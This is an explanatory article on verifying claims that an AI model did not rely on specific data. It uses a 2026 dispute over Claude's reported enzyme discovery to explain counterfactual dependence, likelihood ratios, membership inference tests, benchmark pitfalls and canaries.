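# Verifying claims about which information an AI model relied on

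## What it means to say a model did not rely on some data

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, and people dispute which parts of it influenced a model's answers. Novelists ask whether a chatbot learned from their books, patients whether a deleted medical record still affects a model, and scientists whether an AI system's discovery began in their own notes. A developer who answers no is making a claim of non-reliance, which states that a model, or one of its outputs, did not depend on specified data. Researchers have devised checks for such claims, from statistical tests of a model's behaviour to cryptographic proofs about its training. What a check can establish depends on exactly what the developer is claiming, and a dispute in September 2026 involved several different claims.

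### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its AI model Claude (copies of the model that each work through a task) had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

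ART, the system Anthropic publicised, has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template), a partner gene beside it, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic's claim to novelty is based on the array and the partner gene. The repeats are laid out like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

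Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*, a Turkish summary of the same reporting, adds that the team had studied the system for four years, had used Anthropic's models regularly for three, and had published none of the work. Mestre worried that the team's information had been used to train later versions of the model.

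Mestre raised this as a possibility. The headline *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus* (Martínez Ron, 2026) was stronger, describing a suspicion that the AI had stolen his ideas. But in CNN's coverage of the dispute, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding" and did not allege deliberate copying. According to Recul's summary of that interview, he said he could not demonstrate deliberate copying and thought it more plausible that the search drew on a good deal of prior knowledge and human direction.

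Anadolu Ajansı quotes Anthropic as replying that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. Anthropic did not dispute in that reply that the Copenhagen team had the same system in its files, or claim that the agents would have found ART whatever the training data contained.

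The dates narrow down which chat records matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), drawing on the New York Times story, says Mestre first encountered the enzymes in 2022 and had known of the repeats for "more than one year" by September 2026. Other scientists had already described the enzyme, so the relevant chats are those that mentioned the array of repeats, and a 2023 chat that mentioned only the enzyme would explain little about the match.

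Whether Anthropic's policy allowed it to train on those chats is a separate question from whether it did. Until the summer of 2025, the company's stated practice was to leave consumer chats out of training, except for conversations that users submitted as feedback or that its safety systems flagged. In August 2025 it revised its consumer terms to let people on the Free, Pro and Max plans allow or refuse the use of their chats for training. The notice to existing users showed the setting already switched on. The permission covered only new chats and old ones that a user reopened. Business, education and API accounts were under commercial terms, which ruled out such training by default. Recul describes Mestre's as a private Claude account. If it was on a consumer plan with the setting on, the revised policy allowed Anthropic to train on his new and reopened chats. The policy alone therefore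 does not support the denial, which is about what Anthropic did and refers to "Claude" without giving a version.

### Four different claims

A developer who says that a model did not rely on someone's data could mean any of these:

- The record was not in the training data.
- The output would have been the same without the record.
- The information came from another source.
- Nobody supplied the information while the model was answering.

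Anthropic's statement about user transcripts belongs to the first line. It is a denial of membership, the presence of a given record in a model's training data. Even if that denial is true, the information in the record may have reached the model through another source, such as a conference abstract or a colleague's public code. Developers also train models on text written by other models, so a company could truthfully say that no transcript was in the data even though a machine-written paraphrase of one was. Nothing in the reporting suggests that this happened with ART, but a denial meant to exclude it has to specify the model version, the records, and what counts as a copy or a derivative.

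Membership in the training data does not imply that a record made a difference to an output. A large model's training set contains trillions of words, and most single records could be removed without visibly changing a given answer. But if neither the record nor anything derived from it entered the training data, and nobody supplied it afterwards, the output cannot have depended on it. Developers therefore tend to claim non-membership, which is a matter of record-keeping, whereas showing that an output would have been the same without the record requires an experiment.

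Saying that the information came from elsewhere is a positive claim that needs its own evidence. With ART, the obvious other source is the DNA itself. The sequences contain the repeats, and according to Recul, one agent wrote that it could see them "by eye". Knowledge of the system may also have been circulating among specialists. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems", a remark that Bot Mutiny repeats. Both facts make an innocent match more likely, but neither establishes which source the agents used, because a source can be available without being used. Anthropic's statement that it knew of no published description supports the claim of novelty, but it also weakens one innocent explanation of the match, that Claude had read about ART in the literature.

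The last item on the list concerns what the model is given when it is used. A model can draw on information that was never in its training data if a prompt, a retrieved file or a database search result contains it. Anthropic says its biologists cannot see user chats, which would rule out one route, from Mestre's account through a scientist to the agents' instructions. A scientist who had heard about the Copenhagen work in conversation could still have influenced those instructions, and Mestre's remark about human direction expresses roughly this suspicion. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's technical report as describing a search campaign that ran "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". During the search itself, then, such information could have reached the agents only through the initial prompt or whatever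 they looked up, and complete logs of what they were shown would reveal it.

### How a record leaves its mark on a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

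Training sets the parameters. The training program shows the model a passage and looks at the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty, called the loss, is $-\log p$: a token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 costs 4.61. After each batch of passages the program shifts the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the average loss $L$:

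$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and $\eta$ is the step size. Later stages of training update the parameters in much the same way but use other targets, such as answers that human or automated graders scored highly. User chats could enter the training data at any of these stages.

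During training, each record slightly shifts a great many parameters, and each later batch shifts them again by amounts that depend on where the earlier batches left them. Nobody can therefore tell where a fact came from by inspecting the finished model. But the training data often leaves a statistical trace. The model tends to have a somewhat lower loss on text it trained on than on comparable text it did not, and membership inference tests for this difference.

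How much of this anyone can examine depends on their access to the model:

| Access | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask questions and read the answers |
| Token probabilities | Also measure how expected a passage was, as far as the interface reveals it |
| Weights | Compute the loss and its slope for any text, and train the model further |
| Training records | Search the data for a text, inspect the logs and, given enough computing power, retrain without it |

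A person with one level of access does not always have the levels below it. Someone may download the weights of an open model without learning anything about its training data, and an auditor may inspect a company's data without ever holding the weights. In the enzyme dispute, Anthropic controls everything in the table, and Mestre has the outputs and his chats. Even a person with full access to the training data would need the text of those chats to know what to search for.

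### Counterfactual dependence

The claim that an output "would have been the same" without some data compares the real model with a hypothetical one trained without that data. An output depends counterfactually on the data if the model would probably have answered differently without it. A precise definition has to account for chance in both training and answering.

Let $D$ be the training data, $z$ the record in question and $E$ the output of interest on some fixed prompt, for example "the answer singles out the repeat array". Let $r$ stand for the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches. Each $r$ gives a somewhat different model $M(D,r)$. The probability of the output, averaged over training runs, is

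$$P_D(E) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\Pr(M(D,r) \text{ produces } E)\big]$$

and the effect of the record is the difference that its removal makes:

$$\Delta_z = P_D(E) - P_{D \setminus z}(E)$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the same data without $z$. Suppose that $P_D(E)$ is 30% and $P_{D \setminus z}(E)$ is 3%. Then of all the cases in which the full data led to the output, at least $(30-3)/30$, or 90%, would have gone otherwise without the record. (The figure is a minimum because the record might also have prevented the output in some runs, and the two effects partly cancel in the difference.)

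When an output is rare, a model trained without $z$ will probably give a different answer even if $z$ had no effect, so checking whether the answer changes can't replace comparing probabilities. If the output has a probability of 2% both with and without the record, a retrained model will almost certainly answer differently, but so will a second model trained on exactly the same data as the first. For the same reason, one retraining run is weak evidence unless the effect is very large. If each trained model answers once, a few dozen runs on each side are enough to tell 30% from 3%. Telling 30% from 28% takes about 8,000 on each side, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even two full training runs of a frontier model are very expensive, so in practice people estimate $\Delta_z$ on small models or use approximations such as influence functions,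 which avoid retraining.

The definition also leaves choices to whoever applies it, and these can change the answer. One is how finely to describe $E$. The exact wording of an agent's report might depend on thousands of records that had no bearing on its scientific content. Another is whether $E$ belongs to one answer or to a whole campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that 950 agents independently look at the same material and a leaked record raises each agent's chance of noticing the array from 1% to 5%. The record matters a great deal for any single agent, but the chance that at least one of the 950 notices the array is above 99.9% either way, so the campaign's result does not depend on the record. If the record instead raises each agent's chance from 0.01% to 0.1%, the campaign's chance rises from 9% to 61%, so its result does depend on the record.

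### Two copies of one fact

Removing one record at a time can miss dependence entirely. Take a fact that appears in two documents, A and B, and nowhere else, and suppose that either document is enough for the model to learn it:

| Documents in the training data | Probability that the model states the fact |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 0% |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so each document has an effect of zero, although the two together account for the whole 90%. A developer could truthfully tell each document's author that the output would have been the same without that document, even though the fact came entirely from the pair. If A and B are two drafts by the same person, the developer could give that person both assurances.

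In the Copenhagen case, the team used Claude for years, and Recul mentions both dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in Mestre's account. If any of that material had entered the training data, the same observation would probably have appeared there several times, and a test that removed one chat would be nearly worthless. The sensible test removes the group $S$ of all data that derives from the team and carries the information, then measures $P_D(E) - P_{D \setminus S}(E)$. A claim of non-reliance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies $S$, since a developer who can choose a small enough group can make almost any effect disappear.

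Individual effects can also mislead in the opposite direction. If document A describes the repeats, document B describes the partner gene, and the model needs both to reach its conclusion, then removing either one eliminates the output. Each document has an effect of 90 points, so the two effects add up to 180 points, twice the actual total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages a record's effect over every order in which the records could have been added. It gives each document 45 points in both examples. That may be a reasonable way to split a payment, but the author of A cannot learn from it whether the output would have appeared without A.

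A harder problem than the two copies is that a counterfactual test can miss data that a model did use. Suppose a model learned of the array from a private chat, but would have found it in the DNA anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, and the test would show no dependence on the chat. Someone who objects to losing credit may well accept that result, since the discovery was coming regardless. But someone who objects to a company using private material without permission has no reason to accept it, because the use itself was the wrong, and for that person the question of membership remains.

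### What a test result is worth

Most disputes about whether a model relied on some data depend on imperfect evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

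For a test of whether a developer used a record in training, two error figures fix the ratios. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of used records that the test correctly reports as used. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unused records that it wrongly reports as used. Then

$$LR_{+} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}, \qquad LR_{-} = \frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

for a positive and a negative result, both taken as evidence of use. Consider a test with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 1%. A positive result multiplies the odds of use by 5, so an observer who started at 50% moves to 83%. A negative result multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.99$, or about 0.96, and the same observer moves from 50% to 49%. It may help to picture 1,000 used records and 1,000 unused ones. The test flags 50 of the used and 10 of the unused. It passes over 950 of the used and 990 of the unused, so a record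 that it passes over is almost as likely to be used as not.

A test like this can support an accusation to some degree, but it can hardly clear anyone. Lowering the false positive rate (FPR) does not help to clear someone. With an FPR of zero and the same true positive rate (TPR), a negative result would only move the observer from 50% to 49%. A negative result is strong evidence only when the TPR is high. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, it moves the observer from 50% to about 5%. A developer who offers a failed detection as proof of innocence should therefore report how often the test detects records known to be in the data.

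The conclusion also depends on the prior. The positive result that moved the first observer to 83% would move an observer with a 1% prior to less than 5%. Weak results can accumulate, however. If a developer used either all of a person's 100 documents or none, and the test's errors on each are independent, then 100 negative results multiply the odds that the documents were used by about 0.016, which lowers a 50% prior to below 2%. Independence is a strong assumption for documents by one author on one subject, since whatever makes the test miss one of them may make it miss the rest.

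The same arithmetic applies to evidence that is not a formal test, including the match between ART and the Copenhagen team's work. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the match would be if Claude had learned nothing from the chats. If the agents had chosen 20 of the 3,500 candidates at random, the chance of including any particular system would be about 0.6%. The probability of an innocent match is well above that, because the agents were looking for striking features, and presumably so was Mestre's team. Both would pick out a long, regular array beside a known enzyme. Nobody has measured the actual probability.

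A company's denial also has a likelihood ratio. If Anthropic would have issued the same statement whether or not the chats were in the training data, the statement is not evidence. The denial is stronger evidence if a false one was unlikely, either because the people who wrote it had checked the training data first or because someone outside the company could later check and expose a false denial.

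## Membership inference on single records

An outsider who wants to check a claim that a record was not in a model's training data can rarely search that data, and has to work from the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the tester computes a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the record's tokens, and reports the record as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. Researchers have proposed many scores, which differ mainly in how they correct for some texts being easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them.

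### Scores that need only the model

The simplest score is the record's average loss, and the tester reports every record below a chosen threshold as a member. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But only 48% of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss were members, because many photographs are so easy to classify that a model has a low loss on them without training on them. The test was far better at identifying non-members. None of the 1% of photographs with the highest loss was a member, because the model fitted its training photographs so closely that a photograph with a high loss was almost certainly not one of them.

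Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a stock phrase, and carry little information about membership. Min-K%, the test introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), therefore averages the log probability of only the K% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, usually with K = 20. A text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability.

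Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, add a correction for how predictable each position in the text is. For the token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, the score is

$$s_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability of a token drawn from the model's own prediction at that position. The score of the whole record is the average over the set $S$ of the K% of positions with the lowest $s_t$:

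$$\text{Min-K\%++}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} s_t$$

Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2 in each of two texts. In the first text, the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the most probable and scores 2.0. In the second, another token has a probability of 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, so the actual token scores −0.57. Min-K% would treat the two alike. Zhang and colleagues justify the correction with an argument about continuous data, where training tends to make each training example a local peak of the model's probability. They extend this to tokens by analogy, so only experiments can show whether the correction helps with text.

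### LiRA

None of these scores includes an estimate of how hard the text would have been for the same model without training on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, supplies one. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without. Each reference model then scores the record, and the tester fits one bell curve to the scores from the models that trained on it and another to the rest. Finally the tester scores the record with the model under test and compares how probable that score $s$ is under each curve:

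$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Here is an example with invented losses, in which every bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Record | Mean loss, trained with it | Mean loss, trained without it | Loss in the model under test | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.1 |
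| Field notes | 2.95 | 3.05 | 2.93 | 16 |

For the field notes, the observed loss is 0.4 standard deviations from the mean loss of the models that trained on them and 2.4 from the mean loss of the others, so $\Lambda = e^{(2.4^2 - 0.4^2)/2} = e^{2.8} \approx 16$. LiRA picks the field notes as the more likely member, whereas a loss threshold would pick the licence notice because its loss is much lower. If the bell curves are accurate, $\Lambda$ is an ordinary likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 16 raises an observer's probability of membership from 50% to 94%.

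By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the true likelihood ratio catches at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal because it reduces a whole model to one number and assumes that number follows a bell curve. Even so, at a false positive rate of 0.1% on the photographs, it caught 8.4% of members, while a loss threshold caught practically none. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best test at very low false positive rates for someone who sees only a model's outputs.

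The drawback is that training the reference models takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for the photographs, at about six minutes each. They also describe a version that needs less computation, which trains only the models without the record and measures how unusual the observed score would be among them. A tester can train those models in advance and reuse them for any number of records. For a frontier language model, though, almost no one except its developer could train even one reference model.

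### Results on language models

Training reference models takes so much compute that researchers long had little idea whether membership tests failed on language models because the tests were weak or because the models retain too little of any one record. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the largest on over 20 billion tokens of web text. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models at a time.

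The study reports its results mainly as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, as is common in practice, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped.

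A test with an AUC below 0.7 could still identify a few records reliably. Hayes and colleagues took about 14 million candidate records, half of which had been used to train a 140-million-parameter model, and looked at the 1,000 that LiRA rated most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not, so even LiRA's highest ratings gave a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, obtained a nearly ideal reference model for a real training run. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and the saved intermediate states of its language model OLMo 2 1B. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training with some passages swapped for documents of their own. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which one of each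 pair to include. The reference model comes from the institute's original run, which used the same random seed and otherwise the same data. It shows what the model would have been like without the added documents, and no outside tester would have such a reference.

Across 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, training on a document once lowered its loss by 0.022 per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, the loss fell more on the trained document than on its partner. But the difference within a pair varied so much (standard deviation 0.031) that the AUC was only 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified 3.8% of members. Allowing for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised this to 31%. This method requires known non-members of the same kind, and it works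 much better on short, formulaic forum posts than on scientific papers.

Without a reference model, the scores did little better than chance. The AUC was 0.519 for loss, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. No score of this type caught more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Tests that need little compute thus perform poorly because a single exposure leaves only a small trace and because tests without a reference model miss most of it.

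### Corpus size, repetition and fine-tuning

Later training steps overwrite much of the effect of a record that appears only once. Banaei and colleagues tracked this loss by scoring their documents at 24 points during the run. Documents seen in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect to the end. Those seen in the last sixth kept 82%, but their peak was about a quarter as high because the step size shrinks towards the end of training. These two differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model.

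A large corpus also makes membership inference harder, because it contains a lot of text that resembles any given non-member, so the model predicts non-members well too. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC Hayes and colleagues measured peaked at 0.753 with about a million training examples and fell below 0.7 for much larger sets. Larger models were easier to test when the amount of data stayed fixed, but developers usually increase both. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the main training of OLMo 2 1B used about 4,000.

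Repeating a record in training strengthens the signal considerably. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, although the extra pass did not help at the lowest false positive rates. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and found that the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false positive rate, the test identified 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that such a test works much better on a widely copied article than on a private document.

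Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) can make single records easy to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that concentrates on the tokens a model predicts wrongly. On GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on news articles, the test detected 83% of the records used in fine-tuning at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate dropped to 1.5% when the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Whether a test can show that a developer did not fine-tune on a record therefore depends on the fine-tuning method, which an outsider may not know.

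Traces from earlier training also persist through later stages. After Banaei and colleagues turned their model into a chat assistant using the institute's full recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Benchmarks that measured the date

For a while the published results looked much better than this. The Min-K% paper reported an average AUC of 0.72 without a reference model, and Zhang and colleagues reported a further gain of 6 to 10 points for Min-K%++. Both used WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia pages about events. Nobody outside a company knows exactly what is in its training data, so WikiMIA labels pages by date, with those from before 2017 as members and those from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

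The old and new pages differ in more than membership. A page about an event in 2023 contains names and facts that a model from before 2023 could not have learned from any source, and this alone makes the model's loss on the page high. A test based on loss will therefore separate old pages from new ones even if the model trained on none of them. To demonstrate this, Debeshee Das and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the model. As Banaei and colleagues recount, these classifiers beat the best reported membership tests on several benchmarks of this kind.

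Michael Duan and colleagues built a fairer benchmark, MIMIR (2024), by drawing both groups from one source. Its members come from the training part of the Pile, an open collection of text, and its non-members from the part held back. Hayes and colleagues report that existing tests often barely beat random guessing on comparisons like this. *CheckMIABench* (2026) confirms this with a cleaned split of the Pile. No test had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of the Pythia models (a family of open research models) from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. WikiMIA is still used, however. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) introduces a new test and evaluates it on both WikiMIA and MIMIR.

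The best results on matched data come from Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched members and non-members of the OLMo 2 training data on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. A classifier given only the words of each text did no better than chance, which indicates that the matching worked. They then ran 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of the oldest methods had the best average AUC, 0.68. It compares a text's loss with the text's size after compression by a standard program. Min-K% scored 0.66 and Min-K%++ scored 0.56, although Min-K%++ did better than Min-K% on WikiMIA.

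Even 0.68 overstates how well the tests work, because it depends heavily on curated sets of maths problems. The better tests averaged 0.86 on those sets and 0.59 on all other text. The other text included real users' chatbot conversations from one fine-tuning stage, on which the same tests averaged 0.62. Two tests that only put questions to the model, and so need no token probabilities, both averaged 0.49. Someone in Mestre's position, who sees only Claude's answers, would have to rely on tests like these two.

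Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the matching. On one set of web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss test rose by 0.29 and that of the compression test fell by 0.31. Mismatched groups can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one, so a test's failure on such a benchmark is no more reliable than its success.

### Near-duplicates

Even when matching the groups makes a test's measured error rates fair on average, a high score for one record may only mean that the model trained on something very similar. Near-copies arise when news agencies sell one article to many papers, websites copy each other, or authors keep several drafts.

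Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how much near-duplicates affect membership tests. They defined four "worlds" by whether the training data contained the exact record and whether it contained near-duplicates of that record. An ordinary membership test distinguishes training data with the exact record from training data with neither the record nor its near-duplicates. In practice, a tester often has to determine whether the training data contained the exact record or only near-duplicates.

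Researchers took 200 news articles with natural near-duplicates and 100 without, and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters many times, varying the training data. LiRA worked very well when no near-duplicates were present, and they set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate under those conditions. When they then trained on the near-duplicates but not on the article itself, LiRA reported 99.7% of the absent articles as members. The likelihood ratio of a positive verdict fell from about 62 to 1. In a related check, a simpler loss test with its threshold set for 5% false positives produced false alarms for only 1.2% of articles without near-duplicates, so the threshold itself was sound.

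The AUCs for the separate comparisons show what a model's scores do reveal:

| What the test has to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact article present or absent, no near-duplicates | 0.87 |
| Near-duplicates present or absent, no exact article | 0.98 |
| Exact article present or absent, near-duplicates present | 0.75 |

The scores are very good evidence that the model has trained on this article or something close to it. They also contain some information about the exact article, but a tester can use it only by training reference models on the same near-duplicates. With eight near-duplicates in the data and a target false positive rate of 5%, a tester who knew of one had an actual rate of 70%, and a tester who knew of two had a rate of 19%. The rate came close to the target only when the tester knew of four. Liu and colleagues also removed every near-duplicate above a standard similarity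 threshold and retrained, but the less similar ones that remained still caused a false positive rate above 90%.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes every trace strong, so the 99.7% probably overstates what happens in the main training of a large model. The same confusion still occurs there. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that were never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on other scientific papers. That shift was 0.042 per token, larger than the 0.023 from inserting a paper itself.

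Shared wording seems to affect the test results more than shared meaning does. When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases, false positives fell to 10%, against a target of 5%. In a dispute over ideas, a test on the text of a private chat is therefore unlikely to be strongly affected by someone else's independent description of the same finding, but it could also miss a paraphrase of the chat itself.

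### What one result is worth

The table below shows how these error rates change an observer's belief, starting from 50%, when the test is set to give 1% false positives. The first three rows use rates from Banaei and colleagues, and the two fine-tuning rows use rates from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models*.

| Situation | Members caught | Belief after a positive | Belief after a negative |
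|---|---|---|---|
| Seen once, no reference model | 1.6% at best | 62% | 50% |
| Seen once, ideal reference model | 3.8% | 79% | 49% |
| Seen eight times, ideal reference model | 79% | 99% | 18% |
| Full fine-tuning | 83% | 99% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.5% | 60% | 50% |

In most real disputes, the figures for a positive result are upper limits, because they assume a false positive rate of 1% and near-duplicates can raise that rate considerably. If one absent record in ten had near-duplicates in the training data, and the test flagged these records as often as Liu and colleagues found, the overall false positive rate would be about 11%. In the fine-tuning row, belief after a positive result would then be 88% instead of 99%. Some researchers argue that nobody can put a bound on this rate for a commercial model. A positive result is also less reliable when the tester searches many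 records, because the prior for each record is low. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents their test flagged would be false alarms. A strong positive does support the weaker claim that the model trained on this text or a close variant of it. That may be enough for a publisher whose article exists only in licensed copies, but not for a scientist whose draft shares its wording with a public abstract.

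A negative result is substantial evidence that a record was absent from training only if the model would have seen the record many times or been fully fine-tuned on it. In those cases it is also evidence against close copies of the record, since they would have raised the score too. If a large model would have seen the text only once, a negative result is almost no evidence. A single private chat would probably be seen only once, so a developer who tested one and found nothing would add almost nothing to a bare denial.

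## Tests of use with a known false positive rate

Researchers could measure the error rates reported so far because they knew exactly what was in the training data. Someone who accuses a company of using their work doesn't know this, but a judge will want to know how often the test would give a positive result for a developer who hadn't used it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can estimate this rate for a large commercial model with an ordinary membership test. They also describe designs that avoid the problem. In the clearest one, the owner makes a random choice before releasing the data.

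### The missing comparison

The false positive rate depends on how models behave when they have not trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected a dataset $D$ containing the text $x$, and who flips a coin to decide whether to delete $x$ before training. If the accuser reports use whenever a score $T(f,x)$ of the model $f$ falls in some region $S$, then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus x)}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big]$$

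In this formula, the text is fixed and the probability is taken over all the models that the developer might have trained without it. To estimate this probability, the accuser would have to train such models, as LiRA does with its reference models. But an outsider does not know the dataset or the training procedure, and could not pay for the training anyway.

Accusers have therefore tried to estimate the rate by using the one model that exists to score other texts it cannot have trained on. Texts published after the developer collected the training data are the easiest to find, but this comparison has the same flaw as WikiMIA. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had never trained on and kept the newer pages as the comparison. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, although neither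 was in the training data.

Even if the other texts match $x$ in date and style, the error rate across many texts for one model need not equal the rate in the formula, which is across many models for one text. As an artificial example, suppose that half of all training runs without $x$ would by chance produce a model with a loss of 0 on $x$, and the other half a model with a loss of 1, while every other unused text always has a loss of 1. A test that reports use when the loss is below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for $x$, but an accuser who estimates the rate from the other texts will get zero.

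Some researchers reduce the differences in date by using a narrow window. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues compared scientific preprints from the month before the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with preprints from the month after it. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. However, this method can test only texts from around the cutoff, and the cutoff is only the date of the newest data. If the developer had last copied the preprint server a year before the cutoff, the training data would contain none of the tested preprints, even if it contained thousands of older ones. Developers' stated cutoffs are also unreliable. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include material from after the official date.

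The last substitute is an unpublished draft of the text, which the model cannot have trained on. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, so a model may assign them a lower loss even if it trained on neither. Zhang, Das and colleagues also point out that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a lower loss to the Harry Potter version, because so many articles discuss Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would then falsely suggest that the model had trained on the novels. A valid comparison would need a model from a world in which everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

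### Canaries

An owner can avoid these problems by planting a canary, a randomly chosen text that carries no information and that nobody is likely to discuss. Suppose a newspaper writes down 1,000 random strings of equal length, draws one at random, and hides it in the code of a web page where crawlers will find it but readers will not. Later the newspaper measures a model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the published string has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1/1,000. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model did not train on the text.)

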